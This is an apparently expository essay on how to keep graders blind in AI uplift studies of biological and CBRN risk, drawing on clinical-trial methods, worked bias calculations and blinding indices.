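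O'Keeffe counted how often researchers used blinding but did not measure how much it changed the scores. The 2012 review provides little evidence about therapy, since 15 of its 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure. MetaBLIND is more relevant because 101 of the 397 trials in its analysis of assessors tested psychosocial, behavioural or educational treatments. Its null result is therefore hard to dismiss as a finding only about drugs and operations.

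A grader in an uplift study usually reads a document and never meets its writer, so the writer cannot reveal the treatment in conversation, as a therapy patient might by mentioning something learned in a session. But a grader who knows the arm may still be just as biased by it. Clinical assessors who judge photographs or X-rays are in a similar position, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of bias and how far patients' own behaviour could influence the outcome.

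The direction of the bias is harder to apply to uplift studies. Clinical assessors generally hope that a new treatment works, so the reviews could treat exaggerated benefit as the expected error. In an uplift study the error can go either way, and a grader who wants the model released may hope for a low score. The usual preference seems to have been reversed in at least one group of medical trials, which compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous form. Unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous form. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* lists these trials separately, with a ratio of hazard ratios of 1.33 (interval 0.98 to 1.82). If graders' hopes differ between uplift studies, the average bias across studies could be close to zero even though individual results were wrong by half a point in either direction.

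None of these clinical figures measures observer bias in an uplift study. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and the trial by Hong and colleagues used blind graders, which protects the results but leaves no unblinded scores to compare them with. To estimate *b*, a blind panel and an unblinded panel could score the same work. The estimate would be the unblinded panel's gap between the arms minus the blind panel's gap.

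Such a test would need a fairly large study. Suppose two graders' scores for the same work correlate at 0.70, as in the earlier example, and the true bias is 0.23 standard deviations, as with clinical rating scales. With one grader on each panel, researchers would need about 180 participants per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Three graders on each panel would reduce the noise that hides the bias, so researchers would need only about 60, close to the size of the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. Both panels should score all the work, since Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that having blinded assessors check only a sample of patients gives too little data to detect a bias.

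## How the arm is hidden from graders

Participants in an uplift study know whether they are using AI, so clinical researchers would call it an open-label trial. They usually protect such a trial by having someone who doesn't know which treatment the patient received judge the outcome. This is either a clinician with no other role in the trial, who examines the patient, or an adjudication committee, a panel of experts that decides from documents whether the outcome occurred. Blinding the assessor is not enough if someone who knows the arm has shaped the material, as in the earlier example of the event summaries.

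After a participant finishes work, researchers therefore need to take several precautions before comparing the arms. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is an unusually full example.

### Getting the work to the grader

A name on a piece of work can reveal the arm to any grader who has met the participant. Hong and colleagues therefore gave each participant a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use in the laboratory and a separate secret code for their samples. A staff member who overheard Wise Wolf complaining about a chatbot could not tell which samples were Wise Wolf's. The codes also followed no sequence. If researchers number participants in order and one arm's numbers are close together, a grader who learns one person's arm can guess the arms of participants with nearby numbers. Drug trials put coded labels on medicine for similar reasons, and researchers "break the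 code" when they match the labels to the arms.

Coding the samples does not hide the arm from a grader who also collects them. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the two arms worked in separate spaces, so anyone who collected a sample would know its arm. Two coordinators, called sample couriers, did this job. They knew the arms but did not help design the study, assess the samples or analyse the data. Similarly, in some open clinical trials, one clinician treats the patient and a colleague does the assessment. A courier could still mention an arm in conversation or handle one arm's samples more carefully, so the job should involve as little judgement as possible.

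The people working alongside participants had much more influence in a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to attempt a three-day task, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with only the internet. An expert offered help when participants got stuck. This could include help writing a prompt for the AI, in which case the expert knew the participant was in the ChatGPT arm.

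The researchers judged most stages by whether cells had grown overnight, and a mass spectrometer checked the final product, so the assessment left little room for opinion. But the experts had plenty of discretion over when to help. An expert who expected ChatGPT users to cope might wait longer before stepping in, which would change the work itself, and blinding a later assessor cannot correct that. Given two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT and three of the five without it completed every stage. The mass spectrometer confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. Both differences are one person, which a single well-timed hint could account for.

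Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend setting a clear standard for when observers may intervene and having several observers take notes separately. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem in their trial by giving participants no technical instruction.

A written plan, unlike a tube of cells, may mention the AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which 527 people with little or no relevant training wrote attack plans, each in one of four domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), and 67 experts scored them. All participants filled in the same form, writing in the first person and the future tense. Facilitators then deleted accidental disclosures, such as remarks beginning "the LLM told me", and the plans went through a second quality check before the experts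 received them.

Clinical trials use a similar method, removing treatment names from case files before an adjudication committee receives them. The common format also hides differences in layout, but graders can still recognize AI-assisted text by its length or style.

The facilitators are the weak point of this arrangement. Each looked after roughly 5 to 15 participants during the sessions and probably knew which of them had the model. They also checked that plans were complete, so they could have pressed one participant for a missing detail and overlooked a gap in another's plan. A study could reduce this risk by splitting the job between two people. The first would remove the disclosures, with permission only to delete, and log each deletion. The second, who does not know the arms, would then check that the plan is complete.

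Sometimes researchers cannot remove the clues to a participant's arm from the material graders would see. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes TRIGGER, a trial of two blood transfusion policies for patients with internal bleeding. Every patient in a hospital received the same policy, so all the clinicians there knew it, and one of them would have had to write any case summary for a committee. The researchers instead narrowed the outcome to further bleeding confirmed by an internal examination, surgery or a scan, and left out signs that need interpretation, such as how severe a patient's symptoms were.

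They accepted that they might miss a few patients who were too ill for those procedures. Uplift researchers who cannot remove traces of AI from a document could likewise score only the items that need little judgement, but they would miss some of what makes a plan good or bad.

Timing can reveal the arm even when the work itself does not. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI succeeded at one task about six days sooner on average. A staff member who assessed samples as they arrived could reasonably have guessed that the early successes came from the AI arm. The researchers removed this clue by mixing samples from both arms and assessing them in batches. With mixed batches, if assessors become stricter over time, the change also affects both arms equally. Clinical trials get the same protection when a central laboratory receives samples from every arm in no particular order.

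Instruments produced most of the readings, and staff also verified data that participants submitted for two of the five tasks. Blinding therefore mattered more for handling and checking than for the measurements themselves.

### Two versions of the same plan

Shuffling the work is not enough to hide the arm from graders when the same person produces some of it with AI and some without. Gupta and colleagues divided their participants into three groups of similar size. One group planned for a day without the model, and another planned for a day with it. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. The researchers measured the model's help with new plans by comparing first-day plans written with and without it, and its help with revision by comparing each crossover participant's two versions.

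All the experts were blind to whether a plan had involved the model, but Gupta and colleagues do not say whether one expert could receive both versions of a plan. An expert who did would probably recognise them as the same plan and conclude that the more developed version was the one revised with AI.

If the study assigned plans to experts at random, at least one technical expert would have seen both the original and revised versions of about 32% of the chemical plans. Two of 12 technical experts scored each plan, so the chance that the revised version went to two different experts is (10/12) × (9/11), or about 68%. With 45 crossover participants in the chemical domain, the other 32% comes to about 14 plans. That doesn't count any overlap among the experts in security and terrorism who also scored each plan.

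If the same expert saw both versions of a plan, the blind would fail almost completely, and nearly all of *b*, the shift caused by believing that AI was involved, would enter the comparison. The expert might also score the second version higher just because it was visibly a revision. The one good reason to use the same expert twice is that the expert's leniency cancels out within each pair. Researchers can get most of that benefit more safely by sending the two versions to different experts and giving every expert about as many originals as revisions.

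Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a measure rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new plans and revisions. Inflated scores for revisions therefore could not produce a finding of material uplift on their own, although deflated ones could prevent it. Only the radiological domain met the rule. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so even with blinded grading, some of the improvement in revision scores on the second day may have come from four more hours of work.

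The experts also rated whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Depending on the domain, between 19% and 69% of these ratings were at expert level or above. Experts have to know that AI was involved to give this rating, as they do when they rate uplift directly. If the same experts also scored the quality of the plan, they needed to do that first to stay blind, but Gupta and colleagues do not report the order.

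### Separate scores and a rule for disagreements

A grader who suspects that a plan came from the AI arm can unblind the others by saying so. Scoring alone keeps graders from sharing such suspicions. Members of clinical adjudication committees often record their own verdicts before they confer, which also documents how far they disagreed.

In OpenAI's January 2024 GPT-4 study, an outside expert scored each answer against a detailed rubric without being told whether the participant had used GPT-4. The expert had a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience of assessing biological threats. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again. OpenAI does not say whether the second expert scored the answers before seeing the first expert's numbers, but the word "confirmed" suggests a review of existing scores.

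When a second person reviews an existing score, the first grader's mistakes can carry over into the final number, so the review is not an independent measurement. In the earlier example of a 10-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.70 between graders, each grader's random error is typically about 1.1 points. Averaging two independent scores would reduce it to about 0.8, but reviewing one score may not reduce it as much.

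Suppose the second grader forms a private opinion but objects only if it differs from the first score by more than 2 points. About 80% of the first scores would stand, with all their error. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because seeing the first score tends to pull the second grader's opinion towards it.

Confirmation by a second expert can still catch slips and gross misreadings. Under OpenAI's rubric, one such error could change a score by several points, because a participant who missed a basic step received no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. If the blind held, these errors affected both arms alike and made the results noisier without favouring either. But if the first expert had worked out which answers came from the AI arm, a colleague who only confirmed the scores would probably have left the bias in place.

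Graders who score separately can lose much of the benefit by then discussing their scores. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study at the research organisation RAND that used the Delphi method, in which experts score alone, hear one another's reasons and then score again. In the main comparison, 12 teams of three wrote attack plans. Four teams had access only to the internet, and eight also had access to one of two language models. Eight adjudicators, four experts in biology and four in security, rated each plan's feasibility in their own field from 1 to 9.

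The adjudicators gave their first ratings before a two-day meeting. For each plan, the adjudicator who had given the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one who had given the highest. The others then added any new points, and everyone submitted a final score.

This order lets dissenters make their case, which is useful when one of them has noticed a flaw that the rest missed. It would also let an adjudicator who recognised a chatbot's prose share that suspicion with seven colleagues before they gave their final scores. Whether this was a danger at RAND depends on what the adjudicators already knew. Mouton and colleagues describe the scoring at length, but they do not state in their main text whether the adjudicators knew which teams had a language model.

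Plans from teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). The discussion appears to have moved scores by more than that, since Mouton and colleagues report that formal adjudication was associated with an average fall of more than half a point. An equal fall in both arms would not affect the comparison, but if scores fell a quarter of a point more in one arm than in the other, that gap would be larger than the measured difference. Publishing each arm's average before and after discussion would show whether scores fell equally.

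In the same study, skipping a grading step may have changed which team ranked first. Besides the 12 main teams, RAND recruited three with unusual mixes of skills, including one that was expert at getting around language models' safeguards. That team started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without meeting to discuss it. The plan received 5.24, the highest score of all 15 teams, just ahead of a plan with 5.11. If discussion had lowered its score by the usual half point, it would have lost first place. Mouton and colleagues point out the difference in procedure, and they conclude from the team's chat logs that the team owed its result mainly to careful reading of published research.

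Mouton and colleagues found that their adjudicators mostly agreed from the start, and suggest that future panels discuss only major discrepancies. The Amazon study used a similar rule. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan separately. If either pair differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimated probability, another expert scored the plan as an adjudicator, so each plan had four to six ratings.

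A written rule like this prevents researchers from calling for another opinion only when they dislike a score. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* also describes a clinical precedent from TAPPS, a trial of two treatments for fluid around the lungs. If an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space around the lung, the patient's own clinician, who knew the treatment, could order another drainage procedure. In less clear cases, the clinician had to agree with a colleague who did not know the treatment. If they disagreed, the trial's chief investigator, who was also blinded, decided.

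In the Amazon study, the adjudicator's score was averaged with the other scores instead of replacing them. If two experts give a plan 2 and 8 and the adjudicator gives it 7, the final score is 5.7, not the 7 it would be if the adjudicator's score replaced theirs. Averaging is more cautious when nobody knows who is right, but it keeps part of any mistake the adjudicator was brought in to resolve.

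The probability threshold is also coarse when most estimates are low. Technical experts gave biological plans, on average, about a 7% chance of delivering a weapon successfully. One expert could say 2% and another 30%, a fifteenfold difference, without triggering a further rating. More importantly, the rule responds only to disagreement, so it misses any bias that two experts share.

### Decisions made before the code is broken

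The last precaution is to hide the arms from the people who analyse the scores. Analysts who can see which arm is ahead may choose the statistical test, pass mark or exclusions that give the answer they hoped for, perhaps without noticing. Drug researchers guard against this by writing a statistical analysis plan, which sets out the calculations in advance. Hong and colleagues wrote such a plan, guided by an international standard for drug trials. They registered it after the trial had started, so its date alone would not rule out the influence of early results. A better reason to trust the plan is that they finished both it and the analysis software before unblinding.

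The choice of analysis can determine whether uplift counts as significant. OpenAI found no significant uplift in its GPT-4 study after correcting for multiple comparisons, but noted in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Both approaches are defensible, so researchers should choose one before they can see how the choice affects the result.

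Hong and colleagues changed their planned statistical test for the main outcome before unblinding, because too few participants had succeeded for the original test to be suitable. They also cut a pass mark to a fifth of its original level after the study but before unblinding, which sounds more worrying. They lowered it because participants had worked with small amounts of material, and based the new mark on what the trial's own staff could achieve.

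Suppose that lowering the pass mark would let 20 more people pass, 14 from the AI arm and 6 from the control arm. A researcher who knew the arms could see that the change would add eight more passes to the AI arm than to the control arm. A blind researcher would see only the total, and might still want more people to pass, but could not tell which arm the change would favour.

Even under blinding, an easier pass mark changes what counts as success and may by chance help one arm more than the other. Blinding also protects less if a researcher has already formed an impression of which arm is doing better, because they could then partly foresee the effect. Reporting the results under both pass marks would let readers check the effect of the change.

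Decisions about which participants to count should also be made without knowing their arm. Hong and colleagues planned a second analysis limited to people who had followed the protocol, which generally meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A separate three-member committee, blind to the arms, used attendance logs and the times at which participants completed tasks to decide who qualified. It accepted 128 of the 153 participants, 64 in each arm.

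The exclusions made the AI arm's lead in growing cells statistically significant. The lead fell just short of significance among all participants, but was 79.7% to 62.5% (p = 0.025) among those who had followed the protocol. If the committee had known which arm each participant was in, a sceptic could reasonably have suspected it of choosing participants to produce that result. Even a blind committee cannot ensure that the remaining participants are comparable across arms, because AI may affect who keeps attending. The analysis of everyone who entered the trial therefore carries more weight.

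A blind committee cannot handle every exclusion. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an "amnesty" after a study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. Only the control arm is banned from using AI, so participants who admit to breaking that ban reveal their arm. Researchers can decide in advance how to treat such cases and report the results with and without them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

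The trial's main result, which showed no uplift, includes every participant, so it does not depend on the committee. Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers later added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses the available data more fully than the main test, but it is less protected against choices made after the fact.

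### Five studies compared

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess which arm each piece of work came from. None of the five teams mentions doing this when describing its methods. This matters least for the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which instruments produced most of the results, and more for the OpenAI and Amazon studies, in which experts read what participants had written.

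| Study | Who was blind | How the study limited bias in grading | Test of the blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Investigators, assessors, analysts and the committee, but not participants or the two couriers | Secret codes, couriers, mixed batches, instrument readings, analysis plan finished before unblinding | None described |
| Gupta and colleagues | All expert graders | Common format, deletion of references to the AI, separate scores, adjudication of large differences | None described |
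| OpenAI | Human expert graders | Source of each answer withheld, detailed rubric, confirmation by a second expert | None described |
| Mouton and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | Separate first scores, then discussion and final scores | None described |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | No blinding mentioned | Overnight cell growth and mass spectrometry | None described |

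## When graders can guess the arm

Researchers can delete names and remarks about a chatbot from a piece of work, but AI may also have changed the work itself. People who use AI may write longer answers, lay them out in neat phases, favour certain words or make characteristic mistakes. A grader who notices these patterns can infer the arm even if nobody has revealed it.

OpenAI noticed one such difference in its GPT-4 study. Answers from participants with the model tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. They also scored higher for completeness, by 0.82 points out of 10 among experts and 0.41 among students, although neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI suggested that differences in what participants recorded might explain the gain, because language models tend to write at length, whereas someone searching the internet may find a detail they think is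 important and still not write it down. The completeness score might then reflect what participants wrote down rather than what they knew. Better blinding would not solve this, because a longer answer can earn more points even from a grader who doesn't know which arm it came from.

### How well people recognise AI writing

Most people are bad at recognizing AI-made work. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones, and found that accuracy was generally close to chance. For application statements, manuscripts and essays, it was 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

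These averages may not predict how well an expert panel would detect AI-written text. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Knowing that AI may be involved also helps, and graders in an uplift study will usually know that some participants had it. In a small study of conversations, people who were warned that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not warned.

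Experience with AI seems to make people much better at recognizing its writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read articles and say which ones AI had written. Four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles, but they also attributed about 52% of the human ones to AI. Five readers who often wrote with language models caught 93% and misjudged about 4% of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles. The clue they mentioned most often was vocabulary, followed by sentence structure. Many experts who grade uplift studies now probably use AI for their own writing, so their ability to spot AI text may be closer to that of the frequent users.

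Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, used material more like a written uplift task. For each of eight research projects, one scientist and three AI models each wrote a one-page plan. All 32 plans had the same template, layout and word limit, and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones. Four other scientists, all co-authors of the study, still recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human plans. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or gave its timeline in round numbers. Specific citations, odd jargon such as "blobs" and the word "we" suggested a human.

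Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 identified the source of every plan. They also rated the AI plans about one point higher on a 5-point scale, while the scientists rated the two kinds equally. Researchers therefore cannot assume that an AI grader is blind just because nobody has told it which arm a plan came from.

Graders can also wrongly suspect people of using AI. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, some readers inferred AI involvement from fluent prose or particular words. The paper warns that suspicion alone can lower a reader's opinion of the work. In an uplift study, graders could therefore mark down the best writers in the control arm.

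The arm should be somewhat harder to guess in an uplift study than in these experiments, which mostly compared model-written text with human-written text, because participants with AI may rewrite or ignore its suggestions. But graders can get better at guessing if they learn which of their guesses were right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers judged pairs of texts, and those who were told after each pair whether they had been right became significantly more accurate. Researchers should therefore keep the arms secret until all grading is finished, even for the sample answers they use to train graders.

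### Testing the blind

Graders can guess which arm each piece of work came from and say how confident they are. Researchers can use the guesses to calculate Bang's blinding index (2004) for each arm. The index is the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect guesses. It is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if equally many are right and wrong.

Suppose graders must always choose an arm. Of 50 pieces from the AI arm, they guess "AI" for 40, and of 50 pieces from the control arm, they guess "control" for 30. The indices are:

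AI arm: 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.6

control arm: 30/50 − 20/50 = 0.2

Half the sum of the two arms' indices is 0.4. This equals *p₁* − *p₀*, the part of the earlier bias formula that depends on graders' beliefs, because graders suspected AI in 80% of the AI arm's work and 40% of the control arm's. Half the sum always equals *p₁* − *p₀* when graders must guess one arm or the other. The AI arm's index is then *p₁* − (1 − *p₁*), or 2*p₁* − 1, and the control arm's is (1 − *p₀*) − *p₀*, or 1 − 2*p₀*, so they add up to 2(*p₁* − *p₀*). If graders add 0.5 points to each piece they believe is AI-assisted, the measured uplift rises by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 points.

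*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting *p₁* − *p₀* itself. With this method, the 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 0.21 to 0.55. Even if researchers knew that each suspicion added exactly 0.5 points, the bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The index for one arm can mislead on its own. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reanalysed an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1, which alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, so beliefs differed little between the arms, and *p₁* − *p₀* was about 0.1.

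A negative index can also be a sign that graders can tell the arms apart. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters tried to pick the AI-written therapy plan in each of 18 pairs. They were right in 17 of 54 attempts, and one rater was right only once in 18. Random guessing would almost never produce a score that low, so this rater could probably distinguish the two kinds of plan but mistook which was which. In an uplift study, a grader who made the same mistake would apply any bias for or against AI to the wrong arm.

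An older index, which James and colleagues published in 1996, gives a single number for the whole study. It is 0 if every guess is right, 0.5 if people guess at random and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". It would be 0.3 for the example above. Petroff and colleagues object that the result depends too much on the "don't know" answers. If half the answers are correct guesses and the rest are "don't know", the index is 0.5, the same as for random guessing, although the graders have clearly learned something about the arms.

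The number of "don't know" answers also depends on how staff ask the question. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues helped to run, 29% of patients gave this answer at one site and 72% at another. They recommend forcing a guess, although some people may then refuse to answer. A confidence rating would let graders show they are unsure, but it cannot replace the guesses. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the four readers who did little better than chance rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

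### Good work or a leak?

The main objection to these tests is that graders may guess "AI" because the work is good. If AI helps people, such guesses will often be right even if the work contains no other clue. Suppose graders ignore style and guess "AI" for every piece above a certain quality. On the 10-point scale used earlier, with a standard deviation of 2, a true uplift of about 2.2 points would produce the guesses in the example.

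Guesses based on quality are less dangerous than guesses based on style. If AI has no effect, good work is equally common in both arms, so these guesses cannot create a false appearance of uplift. They can still distort a real difference, because a grader who decides halfway through a plan that it must be AI-assisted may mark the second half more generously or more harshly. A suspicion that forms only after the grader has settled on a score cannot have affected that score.

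*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' answers to clinical questions with and without access to a medical guideline. The researchers deleted the citations, the most obvious clue, and asked three experts in oral surgery to guess which answers had used the guideline. The experts were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. The researchers suspect that the experts noticed both leftover clues in the text and the better content. They concluded that the blind had failed and stopped relying on the experts' ratings to show the guideline's effect.

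A failed blind shows only that bias could have affected the scores. The guideline improved accuracy by 0.61 points on a 5-point scale according to the experts' ratings, and by 0.64 according to an AI judge that had not been told which answers used it. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the judge may have shared the experts' expectations.

Researchers can ask graders why they guessed a particular arm. "No citations" suggests that style gave the arm away, while "these steps would work" suggests that quality did. Other reasons are ambiguous. The scientists in the study by Liu and colleagues also mentioned unrealistic timelines, which may be typical of AI but are also a flaw in a plan. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Some patients in the heart trial believed they had definite information about their treatment when they were only guessing. Someone who doesn't know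 the arms should therefore sort the reasons into style and quality.

The timing of the question also matters. Petroff and colleagues advise asking patients to guess their arm before they can feel the treatment working. Graders begin to see quality as soon as they start reading, but researchers could ask them to guess after the first page, before they have judged whether the whole plan would work. However, this would make graders think about the arm while they are still scoring. It would be safer to have a second group of similar experts guess the arm while the first group only scores.

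A stronger check compares guesses about work of equal quality. Suppose that, among plans scoring 6, graders guess "AI" for 70% of those from the AI arm and 30% of those from the control arm. Differences in scored quality cannot explain that gap. Liu and colleagues' results pass a rough version of this check, because their scientists gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 and the human plans 3.52, so overall quality can hardly have revealed the source. The scores used for matching should come from graders who did not make the guesses, because a biased grader might give a 6 to work that deserves 5.5 in one arm and 6 in the other.

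### The dispute over reporting guesses

Medical researchers disagree about whether trials should report such tests. CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, once encouraged researchers to test whether blinding had succeeded. According to Monaghan and colleagues, its 2010 version dropped this advice, partly because researchers cannot reliably separate guesses at the end of a trial from hunches about whether the treatment worked. O'Keeffe calls the practice controversial for the same reason. In O'Keeffe's review of psychological therapy trials, researchers reported asking assessors to guess in only 7 of the 44 trials with blind assessors.

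Supporters reply that without a test nobody can tell whether blinding worked. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues suggest choosing an index in advance and reporting it with a confidence interval instead of declaring blinding a success or failure. They mention a rule of thumb that an arm's Bang index should be within 0.2 of zero, or 0.3 on a looser standard, but warn against relying on such cutoffs.

The case for testing blinding is stronger in uplift studies than in most drug trials. Patients who feel better cannot easily separate their improvement from their belief about the treatment. In an uplift study, researchers can have one expert score a document and another guess its arm, then compare the guesses with those for equally good work from the other arm. They should publish the number of each type of guess in each arm so that readers can calculate whichever index they prefer. Many researchers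 still skip the test. *Faculty-supervised AI-supported BOPPPS-CBL and performance on a simulated neurological-emergency assessment*, a trial of AI-supported teaching, used blind assessors but did not formally check whether they could infer the group.

### Removing the clues without removing the uplift

Researchers can also try to make the two arms' work look more alike. But the features that reveal AI use may be part of the help it gives, so hiding them can hide some of the real uplift.

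Even with a fixed template, the scientists in Liu and colleagues' study guessed correctly about 77% of the time. A template can also help the control arm. If the template has a heading for risks, nobody will forget to discuss them, so the study won't measure any benefit of being reminded by an AI system.

A length limit prevents long answers from revealing the arm or earning points for volume, but participants may have to cut useful details that AI helped them find. Adjusting for length in the analysis can also remove part of AI's real effect. In the study by Vollmer and colleagues, access to the guideline shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264. Adjusting for length reduced the guideline's estimated effect on accuracy from 0.64 points to 0.48. The researchers consider the lower figure conservative because the guideline had caused the change in length. AI similarly causes some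 of the extra length in an uplift study, so researchers should report results with and without the adjustment. They could also reduce differences in recording habits by telling all participants to write down every relevant detail they find.

Another option is to have an editor or an AI model rewrite all the work in one style. Russell and colleagues found that their five experienced readers could still identify AI articles after paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the human articles. Having one model rewrite the work from both arms might hide the difference better, because all the answers would share the same vocabulary and rhythm. But the model might also clarify vague instructions or correct mistakes, giving the control arm some of the help that the study is trying to measure. Lighter editing avoids this problem but may not hide the arm. Vollmer and colleagues removed only citations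 and similar references, and a check of 50 answers found no change to the clinical content, but the experts still identified the source of almost every answer.

Splitting the work into small items seems to hide the source best. In *Can AI Write MCQs?* (Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues, 2026), 27 nurse educators judged whether ChatGPT or a teacher had written each of 50 identically formatted exam questions, and they were right 51.4% of the time. With longer work, researchers can similarly show graders only the part they need to grade. Adjudicators in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* saw doctors' diagnoses without anything that could identify the arm.

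The table below shows the share of a grader's bias that would reach the result if these guesses matched what people believed while scoring.

| Who guessed | Material | Correct guesses | *p₁* − *p₀* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues' experts | Clinical answers without citations | 98.5% | 0.97 |
| Russell and colleagues' frequent AI users | Articles | about 94% | 0.89 |
| Liu and colleagues' scientists | One-page plans in a template | about 77% | 0.51 |
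| Russell and colleagues' other readers | Articles | about 52% | 0.05 |
| Alnomasy and colleagues' educators | Single exam questions | 51.4% | 0.03 |

The studies differ in more than the length of the material, so shorter items may not have caused the lower accuracy in the table. Splitting a plan can also hide flaws, because ten sound steps may not work together, and graders who each see one step would not notice. One panel could score the separate items while another scores whole plans, with a guess test for each. If uplift appeared only in the whole-plan scores, readers could check whether that panel had also been much better at guessing the arm.

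Before using one of these methods, researchers can test it on a few plans to see how much real uplift it removes. To test rewriting, an expert could compare each original plan with its rewritten version and count the rubric points that the rewriting added or removed. If rewriting added an average of 0.6 points to control plans and 0.1 to AI plans, it would remove 0.5 points of real uplift. That is more than twice the 0.2 points of bias in the worked example, so the researchers would do better to grade the originals and report how well the graders guessed the arm.

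## How knowing which model was used can anchor scores

Developers want to know whether AI helps people at all, and also whether a new model helps more than the last one did. When models are compared, a grader's opinion of a particular model matters as well as their opinion of AI in general. A biologist who learns only that a plan involved an AI system may expect fluent text with an occasional invented fact. If they also learn that the system was a company's newest flagship, what they have heard about that model adds to their expectations.

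A small extension of the earlier formula separates the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose two groups used different models and graders knew that everybody had AI. Any points that graders add for AI in general, *b*, then cancel out. Let *m* be the further points that they add or subtract because of the model's name. The comparison becomes:

measured difference = (*Q*(new) − *Q*(old)) + (*c*(new) − *c*(old)) + (*m*(new) − *m*(old))

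The leniency terms, *c*, cancel if the same people score both groups' work in one shuffled batch. The *m* terms cancel only if the graders don't know which model each group used, or if knowing doesn't affect their scores.

### The pull of a reputation or an earlier score

A grader who knows which model was used can anchor on its reputation. For example, Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Fable 5 was more capable than any model it had made generally available, with exceptional performance in scientific research. A returning grader may also remember the previous model's score and anchor on that.

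Experts are susceptible to anchoring and may not recognize its influence. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents inspect a house and value it, using packets of information that differed only in the listing price. Agents given a listing price $18,000 higher valued the house about $7,400 higher on average, or 41% of the difference. Few of them named the listing price among their main considerations.

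A listing price carries some information about a house, so moving towards it is not obviously a mistake. But people also move towards numbers that carry no information. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 9 gave sentences of about 8 months on average, compared with about 5 months for those who rolled a total of 3.

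Reputation had an even larger effect on reviews of identical work in *Nobel and novice* (2022), by Huber, Inoua and colleagues. They sent reviewers the same finance paper and varied only the author's name. When reviewers saw a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw the name of a little-known junior co-author.

The experiments with AI labels described earlier also kept the work constant, and the effects ranged from negligible to several points out of 10. Their labels distinguished human work from AI work, or different amounts of AI involvement. None compared a new flagship model's name with an older model's, so we can only guess the size of *m* in an uplift study. Its sign is uncertain too, because a grader who expects an excellent plan may be disappointed by an ordinary one and mark it down.

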